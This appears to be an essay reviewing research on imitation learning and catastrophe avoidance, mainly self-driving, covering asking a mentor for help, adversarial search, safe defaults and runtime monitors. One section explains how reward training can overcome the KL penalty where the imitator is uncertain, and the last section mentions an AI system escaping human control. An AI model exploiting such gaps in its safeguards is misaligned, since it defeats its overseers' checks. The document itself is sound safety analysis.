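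In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the example of a robotic vehicle with a human driver who can take over in emergencies. They call this kind of supervisor a mentor. They measure success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a one-in-a-million risk per step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward, which is why an average can't capture this risk.

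Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Asking works with ever fewer questions if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and if experience carries over between similar situations:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \leq L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

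Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, π^m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a constant. Under this condition, taking the mentor's action from a similar situation x' is nearly as safe as taking the right action for x.

This condition is hard to meet when situations are described by camera images, because a distant child stepping off the curb changes only a few pixels but reverses the right decision. Plaut and colleagues allow any description of the situation, so the condition could hold for one in which a child in the road makes a large difference. But the description must include the information that determines the right action. If the mentor can hear a siren and the imitator can't, two situations can look identical to the imitator and still require different actions.

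### Moving the questions to before the drive

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) assumes that nobody can review an action in time. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, the system can show a judge any sequence of observations and actions, real or invented, but it can no longer consult the judge once it is acting in the world.

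The judge marks a sequence as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible. With unlimited time, one could run the system in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to its training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remained. There are far too many environments for that, so Christiano suggests training an adversary to look for the dangerous ones, though he doesn't expect this to work by itself. ADV-0 uses an attacking vehicle in a similar way, but it searches only the movements of other vehicles.

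Christiano also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever happens around it. A commenter on the post objects that this can't hold if the judge considers only outcomes and anything can happen in the environment. For example, a truck can cross the median and hit a car that did everything right. The judge therefore has to decide whether the system made a bad decision given what it could have known. If a child is hidden behind a bus, the judge has to decide whether the car should have slowed down before anyone could see the child.

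Later posts show how hard it is to turn this into a guarantee. *Online Learning 3* explains that standard guarantees often allow a loss proportional to the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which makes them almost worthless when the worst outcome is extremely bad. *Online Learning 2* gives conditions under which a system can learn to avoid catastrophes, but says they are tricky to meet. One condition is a separate training phase in which failures do no harm. Simulators provide this for driving, as long as the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

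### Time to stop and ask

An imitator that drafts contracts or plans a chemical experiment can often wait an hour for an answer, whereas lack of time is the main obstacle to asking for help in a car. This is probably the most useful difference between driving and other work. Cohen and colleagues review experiments in which imitators that asked for help when they predicted a large error, or when several trained copies disagreed, learned with few questions and limited losses. But all of those experiments restart after a failure, so they don't show what happens when a mistake is permanent.

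Having time to ask a person for help doesn't help an imitator that is confidently wrong. A policy that relies on the brake light to decide when to brake isn't uncertain when the light is off, and other policies trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake. The person asked also has to understand the situation, and may not if it is new to everyone.

Waiting can be harmful too. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Christiano asks whether many systems might all stop and wait at once. If thousands of robotaxis met the same unfamiliar event, such as a city-wide power cut, they could block the roads that ambulances need, and there might not be enough people to answer the robotaxis' requests for help.

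### A safe default

A safe default is an action that carries little risk in any situation the system may face. Cars don't have one, because stopping in a freeway lane can be fatal. By contrast, a program that drafts email can leave the email unsent, and a robot arm above a table can usually stop moving.

How much a safe default helps depends on whether the imitator recognizes when to use it. Suppose an imitator fails in 10% of dangerous situations, but can recognize 90% of dangerous situations in time to switch to a perfectly safe default. Its failure rate would fall to 1% if failures were as common in the situations it doesn't recognize as in the ones it does. The rate would probably be higher, because the imitator is more likely to act wrongly in situations it misreads.

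The best evidence comes from robotics. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) added a monitor to robot-arm policies trained by imitation. They note that such policies often fail even in situations that resemble their training data. To avoid breaking things, they built a digital copy of the scene and recorded about 500 disturbed runs per task, about 40% of which failed. They trained a network on these runs to predict the lowest safety score the arm would reach if it continued. When the prediction approaches zero, the monitor steers the arm back toward actions that worked.

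Ahmed and Begum report that, on two real tasks, policies that had failed when disturbed succeeded consistently with the monitor. But their assurance holds only if objects stay visible and within five centimeters and 30 degrees of their expected positions. The monitor corrects small departures from known situations, similar to the altered paths in ChauffeurNet's training, and the assurance does not extend to a new kind of emergency.

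In some activities, such as running a power grid or answering emergency calls, doing nothing is dangerous. Designers of a system that helps with these activities would have to decide what it should do after rejecting an action, just as a car company has to decide what a car should do after rejecting a path.

### Written accounts of emergencies

Driving recordings contain steering and braking without the driver's reasons. But people write about emergencies in accident reports, medical case studies and training manuals, and they write about disasters far more often than about uneventful days. The text used to train an imitator may therefore describe thousands of emergencies that are nearly absent from recordings of people at work. This weakens the claim that competent demonstrators leave rare dangers out of the data.

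It is less clear that reading about an emergency leads to the right action in one. The same doubt applies to driving networks that write out their reasoning, and the available tests don't settle it. Text also has a version of the hidden-information problem. People who write accident reports know how the accident ended, so they may present a warning sign as obvious when the people involved couldn't tell it from a false alarm.

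Even a perfect copy of human behavior might not be good enough. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people aren't safe in extreme circumstances, so imitations of them aren't either. The driver inattention in the naturalistic driving data partly supports this worry, but inattention isn't the same as poor judgment under pressure.

### Rewards on top of imitation

Developers usually train language models to predict human text, then train them further with reward. To prevent strange behavior in the second stage, they penalize the model for moving away from the original imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this safeguard can fail if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs several explanations of its data. Such a predictor gives some probability to unlikely actions when it is uncertain, and training with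 reward can exploit that.

The penalty for always choosing one action is ln(1/q), where q is the probability the imitator assigns to it. If, in a familiar situation, the imitator assigns a dangerous action a probability of one in a billion, the penalty is about 21. If it is uncertain in an unfamiliar situation and assigns the same action a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6, and a moderate reward can outweigh it. So the safeguard is weakest where the imitator has the least data. The proposed alternative is to stay close to an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but this again requires time to ask.

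### Where driving is the easier case

Driving also has advantages that many other high-stakes activities lack. Engineers understand how a car moves, and a crash is obvious within seconds. An imitator might give subtly bad medical advice for months before anyone connects the advice with the harm.

Driving emergencies also repeat. A child running into the road is rare for one driver, but a large fleet encounters many such cases, so a company can count how often its policy handles them. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI system escaping human control, and it isn't clear which events would count as near misses. Developers would have to rely on invented tests, whereas driving researchers can use real emergencies to find where their simulations are wrong.
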